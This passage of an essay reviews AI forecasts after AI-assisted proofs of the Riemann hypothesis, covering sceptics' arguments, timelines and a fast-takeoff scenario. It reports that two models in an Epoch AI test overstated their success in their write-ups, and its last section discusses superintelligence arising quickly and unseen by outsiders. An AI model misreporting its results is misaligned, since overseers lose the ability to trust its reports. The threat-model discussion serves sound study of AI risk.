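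Nobody can yet say which it is. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof but gave up after more than 250,000 pages, calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Williams also judges the proof too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

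Before any of the three big results, the logician Federico Aschieri drew a helpful distinction in *WHAT IS CREATIVITY?* between analytic intelligence, which solves problems by analysing and modifying known concepts, and synthetic intelligence, which makes new concepts that are general and worth having in their own right. He thought the leading models already had plenty of analytic intelligence. Someone on LessWrong objected to drawing the line too sharply, since people understood slopes and areas long before anyone invented calculus, and suggested judging creativity by how thoroughly an idea transforms what went into it. That seems right to me about how mathematics grows, but it also means people will probably keep disagreeing about cases in the middle.

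Some mathematicians would set a different standard. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that theorems and proofs have always been by-products of mathematics, and that its product is human understanding. This may be a good reason to keep employing mathematicians, but it is a poor test for AI, because even a machine that understood everything would fail it if it didn't explain anything to people.

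### Work that no program can check

A proof checker gives an AI feedback that is about as helpful as feedback can be, because it catches every false step immediately, however confident the explanation. Tests of open-ended research have no such checker.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that people had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

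Epoch AI, a research group, ran a more precise test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models hadn't seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their success in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their scores are much weaker evidence of originality.

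These results fit the sceptics' view well, but two questions and one training method can't show what models are like in general. Most human researchers would also fail to match a good new method on demand. The two models that Epoch AI could test fairly are already out of date, and anyone who repeats the test with a newer model will need a method that people have kept secret from it.

Progress in AI itself has meanwhile sped up. A model's pretraining loss is its average penalty when it predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss means better predictions. On 22 November OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the record of this loss for its base models, measured on the company's own code. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than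 from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate the loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

This is evidence against the view that the gains from pretraining were running out. It counts less against Ruthenis than one might expect, because he wrote in 2025 that he believed in scaling laws but didn't think that prediction measured general intelligence. Byrnes can also accept it easily, because he already thinks that most of a language model's abilities come from imitation, and a model that predicts human text better is a better imitator.

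### How the forecasts have done

Ruthenis was badly wrong about mathematics, although his forecast for FrontierMath was close. Aschieri described that benchmark as saturated by the summer of 2026, perhaps half a year later than Ruthenis had guessed. But Ruthenis expected longer reasoning to achieve much less than it did. He also expected the models up to GPT-6 to bring little of importance, but an early version of Astra, which OpenAI released as GPT-6, solved ten problems that people had failed to solve for a decade.

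Ruthenis's account of long tasks also looks weaker now. A Lean proof with 17 million lines is a very long chain of inference, and one false step would have made it fail. The checker helps by flagging the model's errors immediately, but tests do something similar in ordinary programming, where Ruthenis described agents breaking down in 2025. A reader of the Benson-Tilsen and Demski exchange had based his argument on the same weakness, and said he would change his mind if models could complete realistic software tasks of more than 8 to 16 hours. Models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

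The idea that users supply the insight can't explain Price's result, because he gave the model only the problem. It's also a weak explanation for proofs in general, since Lean checks them mechanically, without interpreting them. But someone still has to choose the problem and the direction. Picking one of a thousand possible directions takes only 10 bits of information, so if Alpöge did that a few times, he could have contributed very little information that was still essential.

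In August Anthropic published a new result about the zeta function, which Claude had found by accident after someone asked it to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that mathematicians were no closer to a proof than they had been a week earlier. Three months later Claude succeeded with Alpöge's help. This rough comparison doesn't isolate what he added, because he also seems to have had a newer model and newer ideas to start from. The timeline in his letter begins on 6 October with an announcement by OpenAI about a "Stepanov determinant", so one of those ideas may have come from another company's AI.

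Two of Ruthenis's forecasts are holding up so far. The research tests somewhat support his claim that gains from reinforcement learning don't carry over well to work that is hard to check. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, far short of ten. That estimate predates the strongest models of 2026, though, and the forecast runs into the 2030s.

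It is harder to say whether his exception for mathematics now applies, because he never defined "solved". AI can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years, which is surely part of what he meant. Many famous problems are still open, and people still choose most of the questions. But AI has come close enough to meeting the exception that the rest of his 2025 forecasts deserve much less trust than before.

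He was not the only one surprised. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, and Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted one in 2050. Williams reports that a panel of forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Even someone who believed that language models would reach AGI could have failed to predict the proof.

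Benson-Tilsen's forecasts have done better, partly because he chose them more carefully. As far as is publicly known, nobody has trained a model as good as those of 2025 on 1/300 of the data. His forecast about insightful science looks doubtful if mathematics counts, and it may already be false. But he has said elsewhere that he avoids predicting "math research", because the most impressive work in a field can differ greatly from most of the work in it. His forecast about new mathematical concepts is still undecided and depends largely on what people find in those 17 million lines.

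In July 2025, Demski imagined that within two years an experienced mathematician could get much more done by leaving the details to AI. This happened sooner than he imagined. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### What would count against the sceptics

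Within two days of the Riemann proof, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but argued that current AI couldn't have done it alone. He pointed out that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide the process. He is right that this isn't AGI, though that was never in doubt. Sceptics who expect language models never to become AGI still need to explain why the models got this far and why their progress will stop before AGI.

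Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including making better AI. The mathematician Kit Yates compared the proof to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts first took for a mistake. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), he writes that AI has overtaken people in arguably the hardest kind of thinking they do. Both may be right about mathematics without being right about everything else. AlphaGo was better than any person at Go but couldn't do anything else. Benson-Tilsen had said in the exchange with Demski that an AI's achievements could be interesting, superhuman or general, but so far only two of these at once. The Riemann proof still fits this rule, since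 it is interesting and superhuman but not general.

In July, before the three big results, Byrnes claimed that language models can't figure things out as people can, "not now and not ever". He finds this claim hard to turn into predictions, but he did confidently offer one, that language models will never wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy. This prediction is useless as a test, because humanity would be gone by the time it proved wrong.

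Byrnes also said that mathematicians who study a language model's proof learn something new only in the way that he does when a stranger tells him their name. They already have the concepts they need to understand the proof, he said, or can get them from a textbook that people wrote. He contrasted this with his example of the teenager who spends years learning number theory. He was thinking mainly of the unit distance conjecture, where his claim about proofs seems to be true.

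This test can be applied to the Riemann proof, which mathematicians will spend months or years simplifying. If experts eventually understand it by combining what is already in their textbooks, Byrnes will have been right about the hardest case so far. He will have been wrong about something important if they have to learn a substantial body of new concepts from the proof and then find those concepts useful for other problems. Benson-Tilsen has committed himself to much the same standard, writing that he would find it surprising and alarming if mathematicians started taking lots of concepts from the models' reasoning and using them in further theory.

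Mathematicians could check part of this in the Lean code. A new concept usually enters a Lean proof as a definition, so they could list the definitions that aren't already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Many will be bookkeeping. The interesting ones would be those that many different parts of the proof depend on and that other people go on to use. The companies could help by publishing the models' reasoning, which would show whether a concept came from the model or from the person guiding it. For its ten results, OpenAI released an account that a model had reconstructed from the reasoning, but kept the reasoning private.

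Even a clear case of an original idea wouldn't refute the whole position. One new concept in one proof is much less than a new science, and mathematics has a perfect checker that most subjects lack. More convincing evidence would be a model that did well in Byrnes's experiment with linear algebra, or one that matched the human method in a repeat of Epoch AI's test without ever having seen that method. A model that did either without people steering it would be doing what Byrnes says language models never will.

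The 2026 results should already have made the sceptics less confident, though how much less depends on how surprising those results are on their view. In October 2025 Ruthenis's figures implied about an 85% chance that language models won't become AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that results like these were five times as likely if he was wrong as if he was right. His odds would fall from about 5.7 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, or a 53% chance. Someone who thinks theorem-proving has little to do with general intelligence would choose a smaller factor. But that person ought to have said so before the Riemann hypothesis was settled, and Benson-Tilsen came much closer to doing this than Ruthenis did.

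## Why another kind of AI might exist, and how soon it could come

Byrnes expects another kind of AI to become AGI, mainly because the human brain already does what he says language models can't. If language models never become AGI, that alone wouldn't show that another kind of AI will.

### The brain as proof that it can be done

*Foom & Doom 1* starts with history. People invented farming, science, computers and rockets with nobody to teach them, and none of these has much to do with life on the African savannah, where the brain evolved. Essentially one brain design did all of this. So at least one algorithm can figure out new subjects and complete enormous projects without help, and if brain cells can run it, computers presumably can too.

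The design also has to fit in the genome, which is small. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 essay that disputes much of what people infer from the brain, gives figures that show how small. The genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Only a fraction of that concerns the brain. An adult brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, or about 25,000 for every bit in the genome. The genome can't specify each connection, so it must mostly describe how to grow a brain that learns.

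The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes also thinks that these units all run more or less the same learning algorithm, and that this algorithm starts from random connections and accounts for most of human intelligence.

Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers of the neocortex do. Byrnes points out that a correct and complete theory would let someone program a simulation that could see, talk, reason and found companies. Existing simulations are far more limited. He concludes that a powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

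He also gives an example of people learning something that nobody around them knew. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with their sign language. Byrnes says a language model trained on text without any grammar would never do this. One reader replied that small AI agents in a shared simulated world have invented signals with consistent meanings. But those agents learned by pursuing goals together, which is the kind of learning Byrnes has in mind. They do suggest that known methods can produce a little of it.

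The first step of the argument is hard to dispute, though it took a great many people thousands of years to get from the savannah to rockets. The genome is weaker evidence than it seems, because a design of up to 750 megabytes is tiny compared with what a brain learns but could still be far more complicated than any method in machine learning. Even a compact algorithm could take a very long time to find. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, that people still needed years to get from there to today's models, and that the brain looks much more complex to him.

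Byrnes adds that not much evolution happened between chimpanzees and people, which suggests that a small change made the difference. But a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and people also have language and culture to learn from. A bigger network with better training data could therefore also explain the difference, and that explanation fits the view that larger language models will lead to AGI.

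### Whether people have already found it

Some of Byrnes's readers suspect that the brain's method has already been discovered. One of them quoted Millidge, who knows both neuroscience and machine learning and thinks that AI models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Training programs use backpropagation to work out how much each weight contributed to an error. Brain cells can't use it the way computers do, so any equivalent in the cortex may look so different that neuroscientists don't recognise it.

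Researchers have designed learning rules that brain cells could plausibly carry out. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, none of them matches backpropagation on large AI models. Evolution had to work with slow, noisy cells and little communication between distant brain regions. A rule suited to those constraints has no obvious advantage on a computer chip.

If machine learning already has the cortex's method, the usual explanation for why AI still can't do what people do is that models are too small. Claude Mythos, one of the largest, is rumoured to have about one weight for every 15 synapses in the brain, though nobody knows how many weights it takes to match a synapse. Byrnes concedes that this explanation is coherent. He rejects it because the brain keeps learning, plans with a model of the world and doesn't learn by true imitation, and because the cortex's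 circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers. Larger models may soon settle the disagreement. One reader of the June essay expects hardware that can handle models with a quadrillion weights to be widely available in three to five years. If models larger than the brain still can't learn as people do, size will be a poor explanation.

Another objection is that several quite different networks for predicting text, such as Mamba and RWKV, match transformers but don't clearly beat them. A reader inferred that they all face the same bottleneck and that most gains come from scale, so a better algorithm is unlikely to exist. Someone else answered that the bottleneck could be the whole approach. Because these networks all learn in the same way from the same kind of text, Byrnes would also expect them to end up about equally good, so their results can't settle whether a better algorithm exists.

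What language models lack might also lie outside the cortex. One reader, who had built models of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, thought the cortex and a transformer do roughly the same thing. Both build a huge model that predicts the world. He thought language models differ from people mainly because they lack anything like the deeper structures. In his view, AGI would be a language model with some extra parts. Byrnes agrees that the cortex depends on these structures, so he and the reader disagree mostly about how much of the work toward AGI is already done.

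A language model with added parts, whether or not it counted as another kind of AI, would probably arrive sooner than a system built from scratch, because it could use the knowledge, computers and engineers that companies already have.

### Whether people really learn from less

People seem to need far less data than AI does. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of human games and then from 13,300 years of play against itself. The June essay argues that most of this gap has causes other than a better algorithm in the brain.

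One reason people learn new tasks quickly is that they already know a lot about the world. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that its ladders, enemies and keys no longer looked like what they were. With the main visual clues hidden, players took more than 20 minutes to finish, compared with under 2 minutes for the original game. Similarly, a teenager starting to drive has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects and other people behave.

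Children also take in much more than words. By the essay's estimate, a child's eyes send the brain about 15 times as much information in 12 years as a leading model gets from its text. Byrnes replied that people blind from birth are basically as intelligent as others, although he recalled that more than 99% of sensory information is visual. If so, a blind child of 12 has received only about 15% as much information as the model. But by the essay's guess, the other senses roughly double the total, so a blind child would still get many times what the model does. Byrnes hadn't checked his figure and called the calculation controversial, so his example is suggestive at best.

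Size matters too, because larger networks usually need less data. A standard formula for the penalty of a model with *N* weights after training on *D* tokens is

penalty = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. More weights shrink the second term and more data the third. The essay argues that evolution could add synapses more easily than years of childhood, so it produced an enormous network that learns from little data. A car has the reverse problem. Tesla's onboard computer has room for about 32 billion weights, thousands of times fewer than the brain has synapses, so its network has to make up for its size with miles. But the formula also limits this explanation. Even an infinitely large network would still have the third term, so size alone can't replace missing data.

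The last cause is a real difference in method. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns to predict what its actions will lead to, then uses those predictions to practise or plan. Companies haven't yet given language models anything as general as this. Dreamer 4, an AI that plays Minecraft, learned to find diamonds from recordings, without playing the actual game during training. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15. But on Private Eye, which requires long exploration before any reward, it scored 100, while people scored about 70,000.

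Byrnes answered that he had never meant to compare thirty hours of practice with a whole life. He proposed a fairer test, in which any general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds with books and videos, then 30 hours in a real car. He said no existing algorithm would become a competent driver this way, and that if one could, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The essay's writer agreed that a few ideas are still missing, but thought there was a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That wouldn't pass Byrnes's test, which allows only 30 hours of driving.

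Byrnes and the essay agree more than the essay's title suggests. Both treat model-based reinforcement learning as an important missing piece. The essay predicts that people will assemble it from familiar parts using a lot of computing, while Byrnes expects a new method that needs surprisingly little. The essay does show that comparing a teenager with a self-driving car is weak evidence for a hidden algorithm. Byrnes's better evidence is that people can do things nobody has yet got any algorithm to do.

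### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes argues that researchers could have missed a much more powerful kind of AI, though he concedes that people rarely miss a hugely profitable breakthrough for years and then suddenly make it. His counterexamples include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These show that people overlook things, but nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve suitcases, as companies are to improve AI. He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple way to think about it.

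In June 2025 he compared the next paradigm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found even though it would bring a million dollars and eternal fame. "I guess it's hard", he wrote. He answered the objection that billions of dollars would surely have produced a proof by saying that they might have or might not. He added that a proof could be hard to find without being complicated, since many proofs look elegant once somebody has them.

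Seventeen months later Alpöge and Claude proved it. This supports the basic point of the comparison, because the failure of so many mathematicians over 167 years turned out to be very weak evidence about whether a proof existed. It does not yet support the idea that hard problems probably have simple answers, since nobody has shortened the proof to a length people can read.

The proof also makes the comparison less useful for predicting when the next paradigm will arrive. In 2025 the comparison suggested that the paradigm could stay out of reach for decades despite everyone's efforts, but it now suggests that a problem can seem as far from a solution as ever until shortly before someone solves it with AI's help. This makes the comparison much less comforting for people who, like Byrnes, hope that AGI is far off.

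Finding a new paradigm is harder than proving a theorem in some ways and easier in others. Mathematicians working on the Riemann hypothesis had an exact statement to prove and a program that could check every step, but nobody can write down exactly what a general learning algorithm has to do. However, nobody knew for certain that the hypothesis was true, while brains show that general learning is possible. Researchers can also run a half-finished learning algorithm and see whether it learns anything.

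### The sceptics' dates

In June 2025, Byrnes estimated that the next paradigm was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050, though he wouldn't rule out an earlier or later date. To people who think this is too soon, he points out that deep learning was a minor field as recently as 2012, and that the world went from no language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. The next paradigm could develop faster than language models did, because companies have already built the data centres and trained the engineers. To people who expect AGI sooner, he says only that researchers don't seem to him to be that close, and that 25 years isn't so long for a hard problem.

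Ruthenis's dates fall in the earlier half of that range. In *A Bear Case*, he guessed that a different approach would be discovered 5 to 15 years from March 2025, most likely in the 2030s, though he didn't rule out tomorrow. He doesn't think many insights are missing. In September 2025, in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's post on AI progress, he still gave about a 20% chance that language models would transform the world or end it, so his overall estimate of the chance of disaster before 2030 was higher than those dates suggest.

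Tsvi Benson-Tilsen expects AGI to take much longer. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he put the chance of AGI at 3% to 10% in the following 10 to 15 years and another 40% to 45% in the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. He stressed that he had more or less made these numbers up, and he dislikes giving them, partly because people copy one another's forecasts. In the July 2025 exchange with Demski, he put the chance that the leading companies' work would lead to AGI by 2030 below 4%.

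Much of the difference comes from how many ideas they think are missing. Benson-Tilsen suggested modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for several things to happen one after another. Suppose the average wait for AGI is 20 years. If it takes one idea that could come at any moment, the chance of getting it within 5 years is

1 − e^(−5/20) ≈ 22%.

If it takes four ideas in sequence, each with an average wait of 5 years, the chance that all four come within 5 years is

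1 − e^(−1)(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 2%.

So two people can agree on the average wait for AGI and still disagree more than tenfold about the chance that it arrives in the next five years. Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, as Benson-Tilsen acknowledges. He allows that people may already have enough ideas to build AGI, although he doubts it.

When people say that the last obstacle to AGI has just gone, he replies that bridges don't stay up merely because nothing is stopping them. Someone has to know how to build one. People have also told him that AI needs only memory, or continual learning, or self-play, in which a system learns by competing with copies of itself. He replies that the first working version of an idea is rarely the powerful version. For example, AlphaZero's self-play is much poorer than the competition between living creatures that produced human intelligence.

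### What cheap computing changes

One of Byrnes's readers argued that language models are the only reason anyone expects AGI soon, because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's algorithm. If language models fizzle out, the reader saw no compelling reason to expect something much better within 5 or 10 years, and called that "a big sigh of relief".

Another reader offered a reason that doesn't depend on language models. A human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. In 2025 that much computing cost about $200,000, and he expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years. Until recently, someone with the right learning algorithm might not have been able to afford to run it long enough to notice that it worked, which would help explain why nobody has found it yet. Soon a small laboratory will be able to try dozens of ideas at that scale.

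He thought such reasons alone shouldn't put the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%, and he would put it at around 20% if progress in language models stalled. The first reader asked why the relevant amount should be one lifetime, when evolution needed vastly more to produce the brain. He answered that evolution was very wasteful, but they agreed that both amounts deserve some weight.

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, or some 67 lifetimes' worth, so the large companies passed this threshold years ago. More people can reach it now. The argument is of little use to Byrnes, because he thinks the right algorithm would need even less computing than the threshold. If he is right, researchers could already afford to run it in 2025, so the price of computing is a poor explanation for why they haven't found it.

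Benson-Tilsen answers a similar argument by the researcher Carl Shulman, who said that AI developers are moving through the amounts of computing that AGI might need much faster than they used to, so each year now has an unusually high chance of bringing AGI. Benson-Tilsen says this holds only if everything else AGI requires is growing as fast. He thinks AGI also requires a few very original thinkers working on what intelligence is. He says many of the new researchers are varying and scaling up existing ideas, and that adding people can't do much to speed up insights that depend on earlier ones.

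A failure of language models might also slow the search for a successor. Demski expects the yearly chance of superintelligence to drop sharply after 2030 if it hasn't arrived by then, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending on computers at the present rate. But the computers they have already bought would remain, and people with other ideas could probably rent them cheaply.

### Scott Alexander's estimate

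On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tried to estimate when the next paradigm would arrive without knowing anything about it. He used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

Suppose a paradigm has lasted *a* years so far and will last *T* years in total. If the present is equally likely to be any moment in its life, then *a*/*T* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The paradigm lasts at least *t* more years if *T* is at least *a* + *t*, which means that *a*/*T* is no more than *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of this is

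P(at least *t* more years) = *a*/(*a* + *t*).

A successor therefore arrives within *t* years with probability *t*/(*a* + *t*). This is 25% when *t* = *a*/3, 50% when *t* = *a*, and 75% when *t* = 3*a*. Alexander counts nine years since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning:

| A change as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
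| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 years | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years |

The last row shows how much the forecast depends on the size of the change needed. Someone who thinks AGI needs an idea as basic as the neural network itself would get a median near the end of the century. Alexander doesn't hold that view. He thinks AGI will almost certainly use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too.

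The formula also assumes that the present is a random moment in the life of the paradigm, which is doubtful. People are asking about the successor to language models now because language models have become very successful, and paradigms may tend to be most successful midway through their lives or near the end, though there are too few examples to tell.

Past landmarks are a weak check on the formula. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, it would have given the same answers Alexander got, a 25% chance of a successor within 3 years and a 50% chance within 9. The next landmark on his list was modern deep learning in 2010, 34 years later. The formula gives a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so the forecast wasn't clearly wrong, but it wouldn't have been much use. In 2014, four years into deep learning, the formula would have given a median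 wait of four years, and the transformer came three years later.

Even if the formula is right, it estimates when the next big change in AI will come, and that change might not produce AGI. If only half of such changes would produce it, the 25% chance becomes about a 12.5% chance of AGI. Alexander's claim applies only if one more change is enough, and Benson-Tilsen would reject that condition.

A new paradigm also takes time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that engineers spent most of that time building larger models, and that a company could now give a promising idea huge amounts of computing immediately. RLVR is a good precedent for fast adoption, since it became a central part of training at every leading company during 2025 alone. But RLVR was added to language models, and a method that can't use their weights or training data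 might take much longer.

Alexander considers his estimate an upper limit on the wait, because the field has more researchers than ever and AI is starting to help them. He observes that companies have little reason to risk money on other paradigms while larger language models keep getting better. When progress stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have. This is plausible but doesn't fit the formula well, because if companies start searching seriously only when language models stop improving, the successor's date depends on when that happens, and pretraining has sped up in 2026.

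His argument does work against people who place AGI in a vague, distant future merely because it needs a new paradigm. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. Lindy's Law would give even 1 in 10,000 for the next nine years only if the present paradigm were about 90,000 years old. Lindy's Law could easily be wrong by a factor of ten here, but anyone that confident would need to know specifically why the next idea can't come soon, and nobody seems to know that.

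### How these dates compare with other forecasts

Alexander's overall forecast is somewhat earlier than his formula suggests. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. A Lindy curve that reaches 50% in 2034 wouldn't reach 25% until about 2029. His forecast is presumably earlier because it includes the chance that language models reach AGI without a successor.

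Forecasters who expect language models to lead to AGI have recently moved their predicted dates much earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development a lot. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, nearly double its previous figure.

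Other experts expect a longer wait. Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and that self-improving AIs probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen | 2023 | AGI | Median about 2075 |
| Ruthenis | March 2025 | A different approach to AI | 5 to 15 years |
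| Byrnes | June 2025 | The next paradigm | Probably 5 to 25 years |
| Alexander | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Ord | July 2026 | AGI | Could easily be over 10 years |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

These people are forecasting different things, but that only partly explains why their forecasts differ. By Alexander's formula, a change as big as the transformer has only about an 11% chance of arriving before 2028. Most of the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% must therefore come from language models, or from something they help to invent. The sceptics' first three forecasts also came before the mathematical results of 2026, so Byrnes and Ruthenis might well give earlier dates today.

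80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed AGI forecasts from five groups of experts. It found that every group had moved its forecasts earlier in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

### Who might find the next paradigm

Investors now back several attempts to build AI that isn't a language model. LeCun's AMI Labs works on AI that learns a model of the physical world. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build AI that learns from its own experience through reinforcement learning. Chollet co-founded Ndea, which combines deep learning with an automatic search for short programs. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, has revealed little about its methods. Silver's plan sounds the most like the kind of AI Byrnes worries about.

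Byrnes expects the crucial steps to come from researchers who try ideas on toy problems and publish the results. If he is right, the amount of money going into these companies is a poor guide to when this kind of AI will arrive, because a researcher with a good idea may need very little money.

Language models could also invent the kind of AI that replaces them. Byrnes doubted this in 2025. He expected them to help researchers as search engines and programming libraries do, without ever becoming researchers themselves. He added that he wasn't sure he cared, because plenty of people already study the dangers of language models and he wants to know what happens after the new paradigm arrives. But if language models can do the research, the new paradigm could arrive years before Byrnes expects it, even if he is right about everything else.

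Tsvi Benson-Tilsen accepts that automation will speed up the search, but probably not by much more than a factor of two. He says most researchers never have an idea of the kind he means, and they wouldn't have ten times as many if they had ten times as much free time. If AI instantly did a share *f* of the work that leads to a new idea, and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. A limit of two therefore means that researchers spend at least half of their time on thinking that AI can't do. If AI doubled the pace from now on, his median estimate would move from 2075 to about 2051.

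The first of the 14 mistakes in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* is to assume that AI research is just hill-climbing, or making one small improvement after another. AI agents are already very good at hill-climbing, because they can run an experiment, see whether the score went up and try again. A new paradigm may do worse than language models at almost everything until late in its development, so agents that keep only what raises the score would discard it. People could tell agents to persist with unpromising ideas, and running thousands of them would be cheap, but the agents would still have to judge which poor results were worth pursuing.

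The evidence on this is thin and points both ways. In Epoch AI's test, the two models that hadn't seen the human training method fell far short of it, and a new paradigm would be a much bigger advance than a training method. The Riemann proof shows that a model can contribute far more than a search engine when an expert guides it well, and several companies employ experts who are eager to use one to study how brains learn. Byrnes's claim that language models will remain ordinary research tools looks considerably weaker than it did in 2025, and so does the later half of his range.

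## How little computing power and time the change might need

Byrnes doesn't know when the next paradigm will arrive, but he expects very little time to pass between its first impressive results and superintelligence. He also expects the new AI to need so little computing power that tens of thousands of people and organisations could build it.

Ten or twenty years ago, people who worried about AI often imagined a small team whose program went from unimpressive to superintelligent within weeks by repeatedly improving itself. They called this "foom" and pictured it as a brain in a box in a basement. Eliezer Yudkowsky was its best-known advocate. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, most safety researchers now think the scenario is extraordinarily unlikely or already disproved. Byrnes still believes most of it, but doesn't think the AI would need to improve itself.

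| What the change needs | Byrnes's estimate | His support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power to train an AGI | About one gaming graphics card | Only stated in 2025, but partly argued in 2023 |
| Work between first relevance and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years | He argues that it is small, but the figure is a guess |
| Time between the same two points | 0 to 2 years | Follows loosely from the other two, but also a guess |

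*AI 2027* estimates that the work takes millions of person-years. By comparison, thirty person-years is 15 people working for two years. Byrnes introduces both of his ranges with "I dunno", so they mean little more than "much less than you think".

### Takeoff without self-improvement

In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff with a rough formula:

rate of improvement = effort put into improving the AI ÷ difficulty of improving it

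In *AI 2027*, the research is hard and keeps getting harder, but AIs do so much of it that the total effort grows faster than the difficulty. Byrnes thinks the research will be easy once somebody has the right paradigm, so a few human researchers could do it.

In February 2026 Byrnes told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that anyone who can make a human-level AGI can also speed it up and run a million cooperating copies, which would already amount to superintelligence. The developers could also give it more artificial neurons, make it care more about ideas than about status and gossip, or merge what different copies have learned. None of this requires the AI to redesign itself. He accepts that it might do so anyway, but by then it would be so capable that this would only shorten the last part of a short process.

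The usual objection is that developers could use size, speed and copying much earlier, to make up for whatever a cruder AI lacked. The first human-level AI would then be big and clumsy, with these advantages already used up. Byrnes replies that a slow takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets an AI do impressive things but keeps it from becoming superintelligent despite hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

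He expects superintelligence to appear in a world much like today's, before its developers have finished testing it. If training is cheap, they won't need customers to pay for more chips, and their engineers' time would be better spent improving the current version than preparing it for release. People outside the project might therefore see nothing until it was too late.

### One graphics card

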